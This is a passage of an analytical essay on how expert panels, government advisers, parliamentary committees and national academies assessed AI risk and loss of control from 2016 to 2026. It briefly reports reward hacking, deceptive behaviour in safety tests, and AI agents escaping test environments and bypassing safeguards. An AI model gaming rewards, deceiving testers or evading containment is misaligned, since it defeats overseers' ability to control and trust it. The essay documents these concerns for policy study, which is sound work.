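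Dafoe and Russell were more convincing than Etzioni, at least on what the survey could show. Its largest group would include both a fellow who expected superintelligence in 26 years and one who expected it in 500, and none of the 80 was asked whether they thought it dangerous. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the report that Etzioni had helped to write. Three-quarters of the fellows expected people to build superintelligence eventually, whereas the panel had thought superhuman robots probably impossible. Etzioni did have good evidence for the narrower claim that few leading researchers expected superintelligence soon, which is roughly the claim in the executive summary.

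### 2021: one sentence on control

Like the first report, the second, AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), was written for the general public, industry, governments and AI researchers. This time the panel had to answer a standing question about which dangers it considered most pressing. Its answer, AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021), begins by observing that misuse, overuse and deliberate abuse were spreading as AI came into wider use.

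In the second sentence, the panel wrote that as systems become more capable and more deeply embedded in society's infrastructure, "the implications of losing meaningful control over them become more concerning". It then mentioned research on making AI systems rely less on explicit objectives, which people easily get wrong. After a sentence about machines that can "spy and even kill at scale", the panel turned to "many other important and subtler dangers at present", which fill the rest of the answer under four headings.

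The short sentence on control differs from the 2016 text in substance as well as tone. Stone's panel had considered machines with goals of their own that might choose to hurt people, while Littman's panel had in mind the King Midas problem, in which people state their goals badly and get what they asked for. This danger requires no malice or intent on the machine's part, so the observation that nobody has built a machine with its own long-term intentions is much less reassuring. Russell had been making this argument for years, and the panel's note on the new research cites a progress report from the centre he founded at Berkeley.

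The sentence, however, concerns the consequences of losing control, which grow more serious as people depend more on AI. The panel did not write that anyone was likely to lose control, so a reader could agree with the sentence and still put the probability at one in a million.

The first of the four headings is "Techno-Solutionism", the view that AI can solve any problem, even though it is "merely a tool". The panel feared that each new success would tempt institutions to hand over more decisions. A system that speeds up social services, for instance, may become rigid and turn away migrants and others who don't fit its categories. Amazon had to abandon a recruiting tool in 2018 because historical data had biased it against women. Recommendation systems can make such biases worse because they learn from what users click on, show them more of the same, and then learn again from the result.

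Under the second heading, on justice, the panel was mainly concerned that people treat probabilities as facts. A judge may treat a software estimate of whether a defendant will commit another crime as a near certainty, which the designers of such tools had warned against. The panel also described how a system can discriminate without using race or sex. An audit of one program for screening job applications found that the two factors it associated most strongly with good performance were being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse. Researchers also found that the risk of a bad loan among European borrowers correlated with whether the customer used a Mac or a PC, which partly reflects wealth.

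The 2016 panel wrote that predictive policing software "raises the specter" of unjustified monitoring. A month after its report appeared, Kristian Lum and William Isaac published a case study of a US city, which the 2021 panel cited as evidence that one such program disproportionately predicted crime in areas with more non-white and low-income residents. The 2021 panel was also less hopeful than the 2016 panel that good software might reduce human bias, and wrote that automated decisions can "often" reproduce or magnify it.

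The third risk is disinformation, which the 2016 executive summary does not mention. The 2021 panel thought AI had the potential to become "a threat to democracy and a tool for fascism". It described fake videos and automated accounts that pose as people who agree with each other. Criminals, hostile states, extremists and ordinary interest groups could all use them. The panel argued that once people can no longer agree on what is real, they begin to argue about who gets to decide, and those who already hold power often win.

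The last part, on medicine, explains most clearly how a harm comes about. The American company Optum sold an algorithm for finding patients who would benefit from extra care. Its designers left race out, but they had the algorithm use each patient's expected future cost as a measure of how ill the patient was. The health system spends on average $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on others with the same medical needs, so Black patients looked healthier than they were. The panel feared a similar outcome with software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, because its developers had trained it mostly on images of light skin. The five-year survival rate for melanoma is already 17 percentage points lower for Black Americans than for white Americans.

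Medical systems also lose accuracy when a hospital orders its tests differently from the hospitals that supplied the training data, or when practice changes over time. Staff then alternate between ignoring the system and trusting it when it is wrong. The panel noted that this was also a central concern in 2016.

Most of these dangers had already produced cases that people could investigate. At least five of the answer's 18 notes cite news stories, which are weaker support than a national academy would want, though they describe real products and real patients. For loss of control, the panel cited a book, Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*. The 17 panel members were asked what was pressing and, as one would expect, gave most of the space to things that had happened. The amount of space is therefore poor evidence of how serious they thought a loss of control would be.

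### 2026: "AI Goes Mainstream"

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired the third panel, which published *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI* on 10 November 2026. Constantin quotes his statement that powerful general-purpose AI tools had gone from "a point of speculation" in 2021 to something millions of people used every day.

This removes the main reason for the reassurance given in 2016, which was that each application had to be built separately. It doesn't quite refute Grosz and Stone, who were writing about an intelligence that could go into any device and could fold laundry as readily as drive a car. A general-purpose system is not necessarily AGI, since it may handle hundreds of different tasks and still do some of them worse than a skilled person. But if one system can write code, translate and search for security flaws, its makers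 no longer need years of separate work before it can do something new, including something harmful.

The tenth of the twelve takeaways that Smith lists is that risks once seen as science fiction are "now emerging" and that existing ethical concerns need ever more attention. The first half is worth comparing with the 2016 report. The second half shows that the panel kept the worries of 2021 while adding new ones.

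The takeaway does not name the risks or identify who once saw them as science fiction, although AI100 itself arguably did. The 2016 panel had called the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels "fictional", and Grosz and Stone wrote that the first report aspired to replace ideas rooted in science fiction with realistic ones. "Emerging" is also ambiguous, since it could describe behaviour that researchers have seen only in a laboratory or damage that has already reached the public.

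The sixth takeaway, on cybersecurity, is more specific. The panel stated without a hedge that cybersecurity "has emerged as a major area of risk for the abuse of AI", which is a claim about misuse. It also called cybersecurity a "possible area in which powerful AI systems might cause real-world harms". This second claim is about harm done by the systems themselves, and the panel hedged it with both "possible" and "might". Constantin reports that AI systems had by then found serious security flaws in code. This supports both claims, since a person can exploit such a flaw and so, in principle, can a system acting without permission.

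The 2026 panel wrote about military AI without such caution, saying it had gone from "a hypothetical point of speculation to a transformative force in active conflicts". This does not reverse anything in the 2016 report, because the first panel did not assess military AI. The 2021 panel mentioned killing at scale in half a sentence, as a danger that AI made easier.

The wording on fake media also hardened. The 2021 report described a "danger" that AI would undermine social trust. In the eighth takeaway of the 2026 report, the panel wrote that AI-generated images, sound and video "have ended" the assumption that recordings are inherently trustworthy. Other takeaways concern the small number of American and Chinese organisations that control the most advanced systems, the strain on energy and water supplies, and the lack of international agreement on governance. The panel also wrote that the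 public had had little say in a technology that was reshaping billions of lives. In a note on a *Financial Times* article, Stanford HAI summarises the authors' argument as a plea to treat the use of AI as a collective choice rather than as inevitable.

That plea concerns control in a broader sense than the one discussed in 2016. People can lose influence over a technology because a machine resists correction or because a few companies and governments make all the decisions. The takeaways contain much more about the second possibility.

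#### Scaling, and a report out of date on arrival

The panel was cautious about future progress. It found that scaling had produced the main advances of the previous five years, but that developers were running short of new high-quality data and the computing power for the largest models cost too much. It expected the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and giving systems more time to reason. It also saw a financial risk. Investment in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier booms, and Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of the gains on the US stock market in 2025. But the panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way", and found that the benefits had not yet appeared in economic statistics or companies' returns.

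The panel predicted that developers would change how they make progress, but not that progress would stop, so none of this is reassurance about danger. In its twelfth takeaway, the panel warned that if the recent pace continues, the next five years will surprise people as much as the last five did. Constantin reports that the panel added in the same passage, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it."

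The 2026 panel may be right about the limits of scaling, but the 2021 panel did not foresee how much scaling would achieve, which is also a reason to be careful with forecasts about it. In a talk at Stanford on 18 November, Wooldridge asked why the field's insiders had underestimated how far developers could get by scaling up the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Rahwan told hpd that the 2021 panel had been very positive about AI's potential for rapid development but had not foreseen the success of ChatGPT.

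### Loss of control in the three reports

The twelve takeaways of the 2026 report do not mention "loss of control" by name or give a probability for it. The closest statements are the tenth, on risks from science fiction, and the second half of the sixth, on harm by powerful systems. The table below shows these beside what the earlier panels wrote.

| | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 takeaways |
|---|---|---|---|
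| What might go wrong | Machines with lasting goals of their own threaten humankind | People lose meaningful control of capable, widely used systems | Risks "once seen as pure science fiction", not named; powerful systems cause harm through cybersecurity |
| When | Not "imminent"; not in the "near future" | No date; more concerning as capability and use increase | "Now emerging" |
| How likely | Such machines not likely in the near future | Not stated | Not stated; "possible" and "might" for harm through cybersecurity |
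| Reason or evidence | Nobody has built such machines | A book, and research on badly specified objectives | Not given for the unnamed risks; for cybersecurity, serious flaws that AI systems have found in code |
| Prominence | Executive summary | One sentence before four sections on other dangers | Part of two takeaways out of twelve |

Only the 2016 panel gave a likelihood, and it was for the arrival of a certain kind of machine, not for a loss of control. The later panels expressed more concern, but less precisely. Readers therefore can't calculate from the reports how much the experts' estimate of the danger rose, or even show that each panel's estimate was higher than the last.

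Whether the 2016 and 2026 panels disagree depends largely on what Stone's panel meant by the near future. If its members meant about five years, they could accept that new risks were emerging after ten without retracting anything. If they meant the whole period they had set out to study, which ran to 2030, then Wooldridge's panel reported such risks emerging four years before that period ended. Even then, a defender of the 2016 report could point out that an emerging risk is not yet an imminent threat to humankind. Only nine months before the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues had judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for loss of control.

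The sentence about superhuman robots is harder to defend in this way because it has no time limit. Wooldridge's panel wrote that few people had predicted where AI would be even five years ahead, and experts in that position have little basis for calling a more capable machine "probably" impossible. The panel did not claim in its takeaways that superhuman machines exist or soon will.

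## Advice commissioned by governments and parliaments in the United States and Britain

Official advisers write for people who pass laws and spend public money, and who need to know whether a danger calls for action yet, whereas Stanford's panels write for the general public. Since 2016, civil servants, scientists, and politicians who questioned witnesses have given such advice in the United States and Britain, and the authority of a statement about risk depends partly on which of them made it.

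### 2016 to 2018: a problem for later

A month after the first AI100 report, the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Government staff wrote it after five public workshops and a call for comments that drew 161 responses. In the covering letter, President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years.

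The staff wrote that private-sector experts agreed general AI was at least decades away, and the council's technology committee shared that view. But in a footnote, the staff gave a range of expert opinion from 2030, only 14 years away, to centuries later. They also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who replied thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. That result is hard to reconcile with the letter, which called such AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. If "very unlikely" means at most 10%, as on the climate panel's scale, anyone who agreed with both would have to assign at least 40 percentage points of probability to the four years after 2036. The staff called the survey's predictions highly uncertain and cited a review which found that technology forecasts reaching more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, a doubt that also applies to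 the letter's 20-year forecast.

The council's technology committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It advised the government to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on the later ones. Someone who expected superintelligence in thirty years could accept this advice. However, the argument fails if the graver danger requires a measure that the lesser ones don't, such as a legal power to stop a company from releasing a system.

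The staff also recommended watching for milestones that might show general AI was approaching, so that officials could tell if the forecast was wrong. Researchers they consulted suggested a robot that could match a person at the full range of housework, and a single method that could do what had previously taken several. The most common suggestion was progress in transfer learning, where a program that has learned one task learns related ones much faster. A program that translates English to Spanish, for example, might soon learn to translate Chinese to French or write poetry in Russian. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from a research institute concerned with AI risk, quotes Obama as saying that general AI was "a reasonably long way away" but that there was some prudence in thinking about benchmarks for it.

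The White House report treats control of AI mainly as an engineering problem. It reproduces a list of problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken at one of the workshops. One item was "reward hacking", in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. In a thought experiment from 2016, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision.

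Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to the staff's statement that many people compared AI's promise with that of mobile computing. He thought the first appearance of life on Earth was a better comparison, and suspected that the staff knew they were understating AI's impact and wanted to avoid alarming the public. He offered no evidence about their motives, though officials who write under a president's name have more reason than most to sound calm.

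Three months later, the Defense Department received a report from JASON, a group of scientists that has long advised the US government, often in secret. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) said that to most computer scientists the claimed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed". It attributed these fears to predictions about AGI, which it described as a small research area with no sign of a revolution like the one deep learning had brought to the rest of the field. JASON expected deep learning to affect AGI "only modestly" and said existing autonomous weapons were "not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals.

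The only outside authority JASON cited for this view was Stanford's AI100 panel, whose sentence about an imminent threat to humankind it quoted in full. This is weak support because the panel had written about the near future, whereas Stephen Hawking, one of the people JASON was answering, had warned about "full artificial intelligence" without giving a date. Stuart Russell, one of the 17 people who had briefed JASON the previous summer, objected to this same move from "not imminent" to "not a risk". Because JASON relied on the Stanford panel, the reassurance found in both reports is one panel's judgement rather than two independent ones.

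JASON was far less reassuring about the reliability of the systems of the day. The Pentagon had asked if developers could verify that AI agents would do what people wanted, and JASON replied that verification was "at present, immature". It wrote that deep neural networks fail in ways for which people have very little intuition and even less established engineering practice. Both judgements can be true, since a program that picks targets can kill the wrong people without having any goals of its own. Motherboard's headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, omitted the second judgement and turned a remark about what most computer scientists thought into a prediction.

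In June 2017, the House of Lords appointed the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider the "economic, ethical and social implications" of AI. The committee's report was *AI in the UK* (2018). According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), the chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, later told the House that the committee had reached a high degree of unanimity after nine months of work. The peers' main message, according to UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), was that Britain could become a world leader in AI by putting ethics at the centre of its development and use.

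That brief did not single out existential risk, and at least one observer objected. The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, urged the committee in *Artificial Intelligence?* to keep an open mind about AI's long-term impact. It noted that Lord Kelvin had called heavier-than-air flight impossible eight years before the Wright brothers flew, and that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". These examples show that eminent people can be wrong about what is possible, but they do not help in deciding which of today's warnings to believe, because eminent people have also correctly dismissed many inventions that never worked.

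### 2021 to 2024: from rivalry to "insufficient evidence to rule out"

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in March 2021, was mainly concerned with rivalry between states. Advisers who fear that a rival will get ahead are likely to see slow progress at home as a danger, while those who fear losing control of AI may see it as a safeguard. A report can therefore express great alarm about AI and still recommend building it faster.

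By the autumn of 2023, British ministers were preparing for the summit at Bletchley Park and wanted to know about the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which the government calls frontier AI. The Government Office for Science's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) has the words "not a statement of government policy" at the top of its pages. Officials wrote it, doing desk research between April and September and consulting more than 50 experts. The office admitted that it gave some of the experts unreasonably short notice.

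The Journal (2023) quotes the officials' two main statements on existential risk. The first was that many experts considered it a risk "with very low likelihood and few plausible routes". To pose such a threat, AI would have to outpace people's efforts to contain it, gain control over critical systems, and avoid being switched off. The second was that, because AI is so hard to predict, there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future systems could pose an existential threat if developers failed to align or control them. One route the officials described began with a system that improves itself and pursues its goals in the physical world without oversight.

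The second statement attracted the headline, but the first is more informative, since hardly anyone can rule out anything about a technology that does not exist yet. The burden of proof had changed since 2017. JASON had offered reassurance because it saw no signs of a revolution in AGI, whereas the Government Office for Science withheld reassurance because it lacked evidence.

The Government Office for Science published its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* alongside the paper. The office wrote that it had deliberately left out largely benign scenarios because most experts it spoke to thought governments would have to intervene. The number of bad outcomes in the report is therefore not a forecast. The office also warned that experts had reviewed the scenarios quickly, in time for the summit, so the report might have missed some evidence or points of view.

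#### The Lords put a time limit on the danger

*Large language models and generative AI* (2024), published by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee three months after the Bletchley Park summit, gave an unusually specific assessment of existential risks. It judged them almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within a decade.

The peers reached this view by hearing witnesses and reading submissions. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's list of evidence shows that in November 2023 they questioned two AI companies, Google DeepMind and Germany's Aleph Alpha, and the Government Office for Science, which had just published its own finding of "very low likelihood". The three-year limit matches the scope of the inquiry. According to the opening of the committee's report, *Large language models and generative AI*, members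 set out to examine where language models were likely to go "over the next three years". They chose this period before they heard the evidence, so it does not imply that a witness said the danger would begin then.

If "highly likely" means 90%, the peers' longer limit still allowed a one in ten chance of an existential disaster by early 2034, which is less reassuring than the phrase sounds. They did not necessarily think the danger would grow, since a steady chance of just over 1% a year would fit both phrases.

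The judgement also supported an argument about priorities. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the peers thought the government had become too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety". They wanted more attention to economic opportunities and to near-term security and social risks, and warned that Britain might otherwise come to depend on foreign companies for a critical technology. Computing's *House of Lords report on AI urges more positive vision for LLMs* gives copyright infringement and misinformation as examples of the nearer problems. The House debated the report on 21 November 2024, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), when more than a quarter of the three years had passed.

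### California: thirteen weeks between draft and final report

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI systems. He then asked a group of academics for a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The group released a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. Yoshua Bengio was among the draft's outside reviewers. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) described the report as its contributors' own scholarly work, which did not represent the positions of their institutions.

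Between the two versions, the group concluded that the evidence had grown on both loss of control and the danger that AI models might help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* reports this conclusion and immediately afterwards mentions o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from April 2025. *California takes another crack at regulating AI* adds that the group relied on what leading companies had reported about their own systems. On loss of control, Fisher Phillips' *California unveils landmark AI policy blueprint* mentions reward hacking and deceptive behaviour in safety tests. Experts were now citing reward hacking, which the White House staff had illustrated with an imaginary cleaning robot, as a reason for concern about real systems.

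Stanford's panels revise their assessments every five years. The assessment here changed after thirteen weeks, probably because companies had released new models and published test results with them. A weakness of these results is that the company picks the tests and decides what to publish. A company that admits its product might help someone make a weapon is arguably speaking against its own interest, but it is also advertising how capable the product is.

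The group's statement is about evidence and gives no probability. Some of the stronger language comes from commentators such as Fisher Phillips, a law firm, which told its clients that loss of control was "increasingly plausible" and that "we are careening toward" AGI.

The academics took no position on any particular legislation, but California's legislators sought to put their recommendations into practice with SB 53. Although there was more evidence of danger by then, the bill was much narrower than the one Newsom had vetoed, and the Assembly committee described its approach as "very light-touch".

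### 2026: MPs ask for a power to stop

In Britain, discussion of loss of control had by then moved from technical reports into parliamentary debate. In December 2025, a minister told the Lords that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The following month, a peer read out a warning from the government's AI Security Institute that, in a worst case, unintended behaviour by AI systems could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" (Hansard, 2026). On 3 February, Lord Tarassenko asked the government to set up a group of experts on superintelligent AI (Hansard, 2026).

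The nearest successor to the Lords reports was *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. In it, eleven MPs from three parties wrote that frontier AI was "advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks". They cited recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. They named loss of control, alongside misuse and cyber-attacks, as a risk that "may outpace" people's ability to understand and limit it, but gave no likelihood or date in that passage. The incidents they cited fall short of full loss of control.

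The MPs listed ten gaps in British arrangements. The AI Security Institute can test new models only because companies let it, and no law obliges companies to report incidents or submit their safety claims to independent checks. The government also lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and the MPs found too few controls on what companies do with their models before release, including how securely they contain them. These last two gaps bear on the White House's 2016 argument that the speculative danger and the everyday ones called for almost the same policies. That argument is much harder to make about containment rules for models that no customer has used yet.

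The report also makes an economic case for regulation. The MPs cited estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and reasoned that people would not adopt a technology they did not trust. This argument holds even if loss of control is very unlikely, provided that the incidents have damaged public trust.

Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had also called for a new AI law, but for quite different reasons. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. It focused on damage to equality, privacy and people's ability to obtain a remedy, with examples such as sexualised deepfakes and software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. The committee wanted a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Both committees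 thought the law had fallen behind, but this does not show that they agreed on which danger was greatest.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further than either. Self (2026) reported in *Burnham* that the prime minister told senior MPs AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human direction. In 2016 the White House staff had written that it was "far from certain" that such a process was likely or even possible. Burnham was speaking as a head of government who wanted other countries to agree that humans must always keep control, and his statement is not a panel finding.

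### Scientists' views and politicians' conclusions

| Document | Who wrote it | What the authors relied on |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2016 | Government staff | Workshops, public comments, published surveys and forecasts |
| JASON, 2017 | Scientists | Briefings, mostly by academics, and their own technical review |
| Lords, 2018 | Politicians and other peers | Testimony |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | Government staff | Consultation with experts, desk research |
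| Lords, 2024 | Politicians and other peers | Testimony and written submissions |
| California, 2025 | Academics | Published research, companies' reports on their own models |
| Commons, 2026 | MPs | Testimony, official and published sources |

Only JASON and the Californian group gave scientists' own views. JASON called existential fears about AI uninformed, while eight years later the Californian group saw growing evidence for some of the concerns behind them. However, the two groups had different members, and AI systems had changed in the meantime.

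Reports by politicians also depend on which witnesses the members invite and which they believe. The footnote to the MPs' central claim in 2026, that AI is developing faster than people's ability to manage it, cites four passages of oral evidence and no research papers. The witnesses may well have been right, but different witnesses might have led the MPs to a different conclusion. Five weeks before the MPs published their report, the House of Commons Library had told members in *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) that people who study the subject still disagreed about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

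## National academies: narrow questions and cautious findings

A committee of the US National Academies has much less freedom than the MPs who asked for a power to halt AI models, who could pursue any danger their witnesses raised. Others set the committee's question before its members first meet, and anonymous reviewers check that it has kept to that question. These committees' reports contain detailed findings on jobs, biology and engineering but rarely discuss loss of control, and readers can easily mistake that omission for a judgment about the risk.

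### From a sponsor's question to a finding

Staff write the statement of task with the sponsor. The statement "defines and bounds" a study, according to the National Academy of Engineering, one of the three academies. It also determines which experts the committee needs, such as economists for a question about wages. The executive committee of a governing board must approve the statement, and its review often leads to changes. After that, the National Academies state, outside sponsors have no control over how the study is conducted. But all sponsors must agree to any substantive change in its scope, so a committee that finds its question too narrow can't widen it alone.

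Members serve without pay, gather information in public meetings and deliberate in private. After the outside review, a volunteer monitor decides whether the committee has dealt with the referees' comments, according to the National Academies. If a committee on employment added a chapter about machines escaping human control, the referees would have grounds to ask for its removal, even if it was good.

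Every committee member must approve the text or publish a dissent, so the findings tend to be ones that a varied group can defend. A consensus report "represents the position of the National Academies on the statement of task", so it does not commit them to a position on other subjects.

Critics have mostly attacked the academies' rules on conflicts of interest. The Chronicle of Higher Education described complaints about two reports, on pain relief and on genetically modified organisms, that had not made clear the authors' ties to industry. The academies agreed to review their policy, last updated in 2003, and to start noting in reports any potential financial conflicts among members. POGO (2021), a watchdog group, still thought the academies' credibility was "on shaky ground" and sent them 11 recommendations. Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in AI because many of the people who know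 the technology best work for companies that sell it.

### Two reports on work

The academies have studied AI and employment twice. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, a member of the AAAI's 2009 panel, led both committees. This pair of reports is more revealing than most because some of the same people judge the first report in the second.

The National Academies' *Information Technology and the U.S. Workforce* (2017) said that some of the biggest improvements in AI were probably still to come. Its committee did not expect the pace of change to slow. The committee predicted that self-driving vehicles would mature and spread over the next decade, eventually reducing the need for taxi drivers and long-haul truckers. It also said that computers would probably become better than people at recognising speech and images, which could affect radiologists, pathologists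 and security workers, and that software that extracts information from text might take over some of paralegals' research.

The committee wrote that people still did better than machines at creative reasoning, unfamiliar manual work and empathy, and that workers would increasingly need creativity, adaptability and social skills. It declined to forecast whether machines would replace workers faster than the economy created new jobs. It also suggested an "AI progress index" to track results in areas such as speech recognition, robotic dexterity and conversation. The White House staff had made a similar suggestion a few months earlier, to watch for milestones.

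Congress requested the second study in a defence act for 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared. *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments* (Blatt, 2024) announced the report in November 2024, although the printed edition is dated 2025. In the report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (National Academies, 2025), the committee wrote that its predecessor "did not grasp the full trajectory of AI's progress". Large language models had arrived and spread faster than expected, while fully autonomous vehicles were taking longer.

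This admission is unusually frank for an official report, and perhaps a little harsh, since the 2017 committee had named conversational agents among the technologies likely to spread. But it did not foresee that one system would soon hold conversations, write programs and pass exams. It also predicted some developments too early and others too late, so a reader could not have corrected its errors by assuming that everything would happen sooner than predicted.

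By 2024 the National Academies committee had changed its mind about which work was exposed to AI. It thought AI might soon match or exceed people at summarising large collections of documents, proofreading, and writing some business and legal texts. Robotics was advancing more slowly, so AI might make manual skill more valuable compared with mental work. The committee expected rapid progress to continue in the near term, but found that experts disagreed about which abilities would appear and when. It told policymakers to prepare for a range of possibilities.

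The National Academies committee was more sceptical about forecasts of mass unemployment. One widely cited study had put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation, and the committee called such projections highly speculative. It cited accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation as a counterexample. Software had taken over much of the routine work and researchers had confidently predicted a decline, but US employment in those services doubled from 0.6 million to 1.2 million between 1990 and 2024.

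One passage comes close to discussing human-level AI. In the second of the committee's three scenarios for human expertise, AI outcompetes people "across nearly all domains" and greatly reduces the value of human labour. The committee judged this "unlikely in the near future" because of the limitations of AI, demographic trends and the potential for new forms of work. Only the first reason concerns what machines can do. An ageing population, for example, may keep wages up, but it does not make capable machines harder to build. The passage is therefore a forecast about the labour market and weak evidence of when the committee expected AGI.

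The National Academies committee discussed AI's risks mainly in terms of their effect on employment. In its eleventh finding, it wrote that responses to concerns about fairness, privacy, safety and national security would "modulate the rate and extent of impact on the workforce". It did not say there how serious those risks were, only that society's reaction to them might slow adoption. The committee also listed public support for research on AI safety and alignment (making systems do what people intend) among the opportunities for action. It reasoned that companies will do too little of this research because it probably benefits society more than it benefits the company that pays for it.

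### The Royal Society's two reports

Britain's national academy of science, the Royal Society, also published reports in 2017 and 2024, but on different subjects. *Machine learning* (2017) dealt with computers that learn from examples to do specific tasks. It raised concerns about privacy, bias, decisions that nobody can explain, and whether the benefits would reach everyone. It recommended that regulators handle problems sector by sector, without one framework for all uses of machine learning.

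*Science in the age of AI* (2024) examined how AI was changing research. It raised concerns that scientists could not reproduce results obtained with opaque and often proprietary tools, and that many researchers lacked access to enough computing power.

Neither report's subject required a forecast of human-level AI. The new concerns in the 2024 report come from its new subject, so readers can't tell from the two reports whether the Royal Society's fellows had become more or less worried about loss of control.

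### Biology: what to watch for

The US Department of Defense asked the National Academies to consider how AI tools for biological design, and the data used to train them, might increase or reduce biosecurity risks. It asked them to focus on transmissible threats that could cause an epidemic or pandemic. The National Academies published the resulting report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, in March 2025.

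AI tools in biology do best where scientists have already collected plenty of good data. The National Academies committee noted that AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, learned from about 200,000 experimentally determined structures. The committee judged that the tools of the time could help to design relatively simple things, such as individual molecules, but could not design a new virus. Later results have made that judgement partly out of date. A caption in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* also says that models had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease.

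The committee also explained what was limiting the tools. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the report, explains that the committee treated biological data as the leading indicator of new capabilities, and that well-curated data were scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Governments should therefore watch for new datasets that could remove this limit.

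The committee recommended an "if-then" approach, in which officials decide in advance which developments would matter and how they would respond. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) contrasts this with blanket restrictions based on hypothetical future risks. The approach is a practical response to the evidence dilemma, since a government need not choose between acting on speculation and waiting for a disaster. But it works only if officials monitor the right developments. An agency that monitored only new datasets would be late to notice a new capability that came from a better algorithm trained on old data.

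In a headline summing up the report, the academies' press officer promised benefits and called for monitoring and mitigation against misuse (Fuller, 2025, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*). One committee member wrote on The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian" as people on either side claimed. Both descriptions apply to specialised biological tools. The Californian group that reported growing evidence of danger three months later had considered whether general-purpose models might help novices obtain weapons. Both groups could be right, because a chatbot might help an untrained person without being able to design anything new.

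### Machine learning where failure can kill

In October 2025 the academies published a report on safety-critical systems, such as cars, aircraft, surgical robots and power grids, whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also funded much research on catastrophic risks from AI, sponsored the report. Of the ten panel members who served to the end, eight worked at universities, one at Microsoft and one at IBM. The ten included Thomas Dietterich, the 2009 panelist who later rejected the comparison between AI and a nuclear chain reaction. Barbara Grosz, who had chaired AI100's standing committee, helped oversee the report's review.

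The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) compared the best image-recognition program it cited, which was right 97% of the time on a standard test, with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The program's error rate was 30 million times the required rate. The comparison is rough because the test counts errors per picture, while safety engineers often count failures per hour of operation, but the gap is too large to be closed by a change of units.

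The committee concluded that existing machine learning methods could not close the gap alone. Engineers would have to build a safe system out of unreliable parts, for example by adding radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to a camera. Suppose a car has six detectors, each of which misses a pedestrian 3% of the time, and one correct detection is enough to stop the car. If their errors are independent, the probability that all six miss the same pedestrian is 0.03⁶, or about 0.7 in a billion, which meets the requirement. But if heavy fog affects all six at once, their errors are not independent, and the probability could be much higher.

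Much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar conditions like these. The National Academies committee explained that nobody can trust a trained model on inputs unlike its training data, that models have trouble detecting such inputs, and that engineers can't find the gaps by inspecting the inside of a large network. Deliberate attacks add to the problem. In one well-known case, a change too small for a person to see made a network classify a school bus as an ostrich.

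The committee criticized machine learning researchers for seeming ready to enter safety-critical domains "without carefully examining all the risks", and developers for having already deployed systems in public without ensuring that they were safe. In 2017, JASON had called the verification of AI "immature". Eight years later, the committee found some progress in verifying neural networks but said critical research was still needed to make the methods work at larger scale. This concern about reliability has changed far less than expert statements about superintelligence.

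### Reading the silence on loss of control

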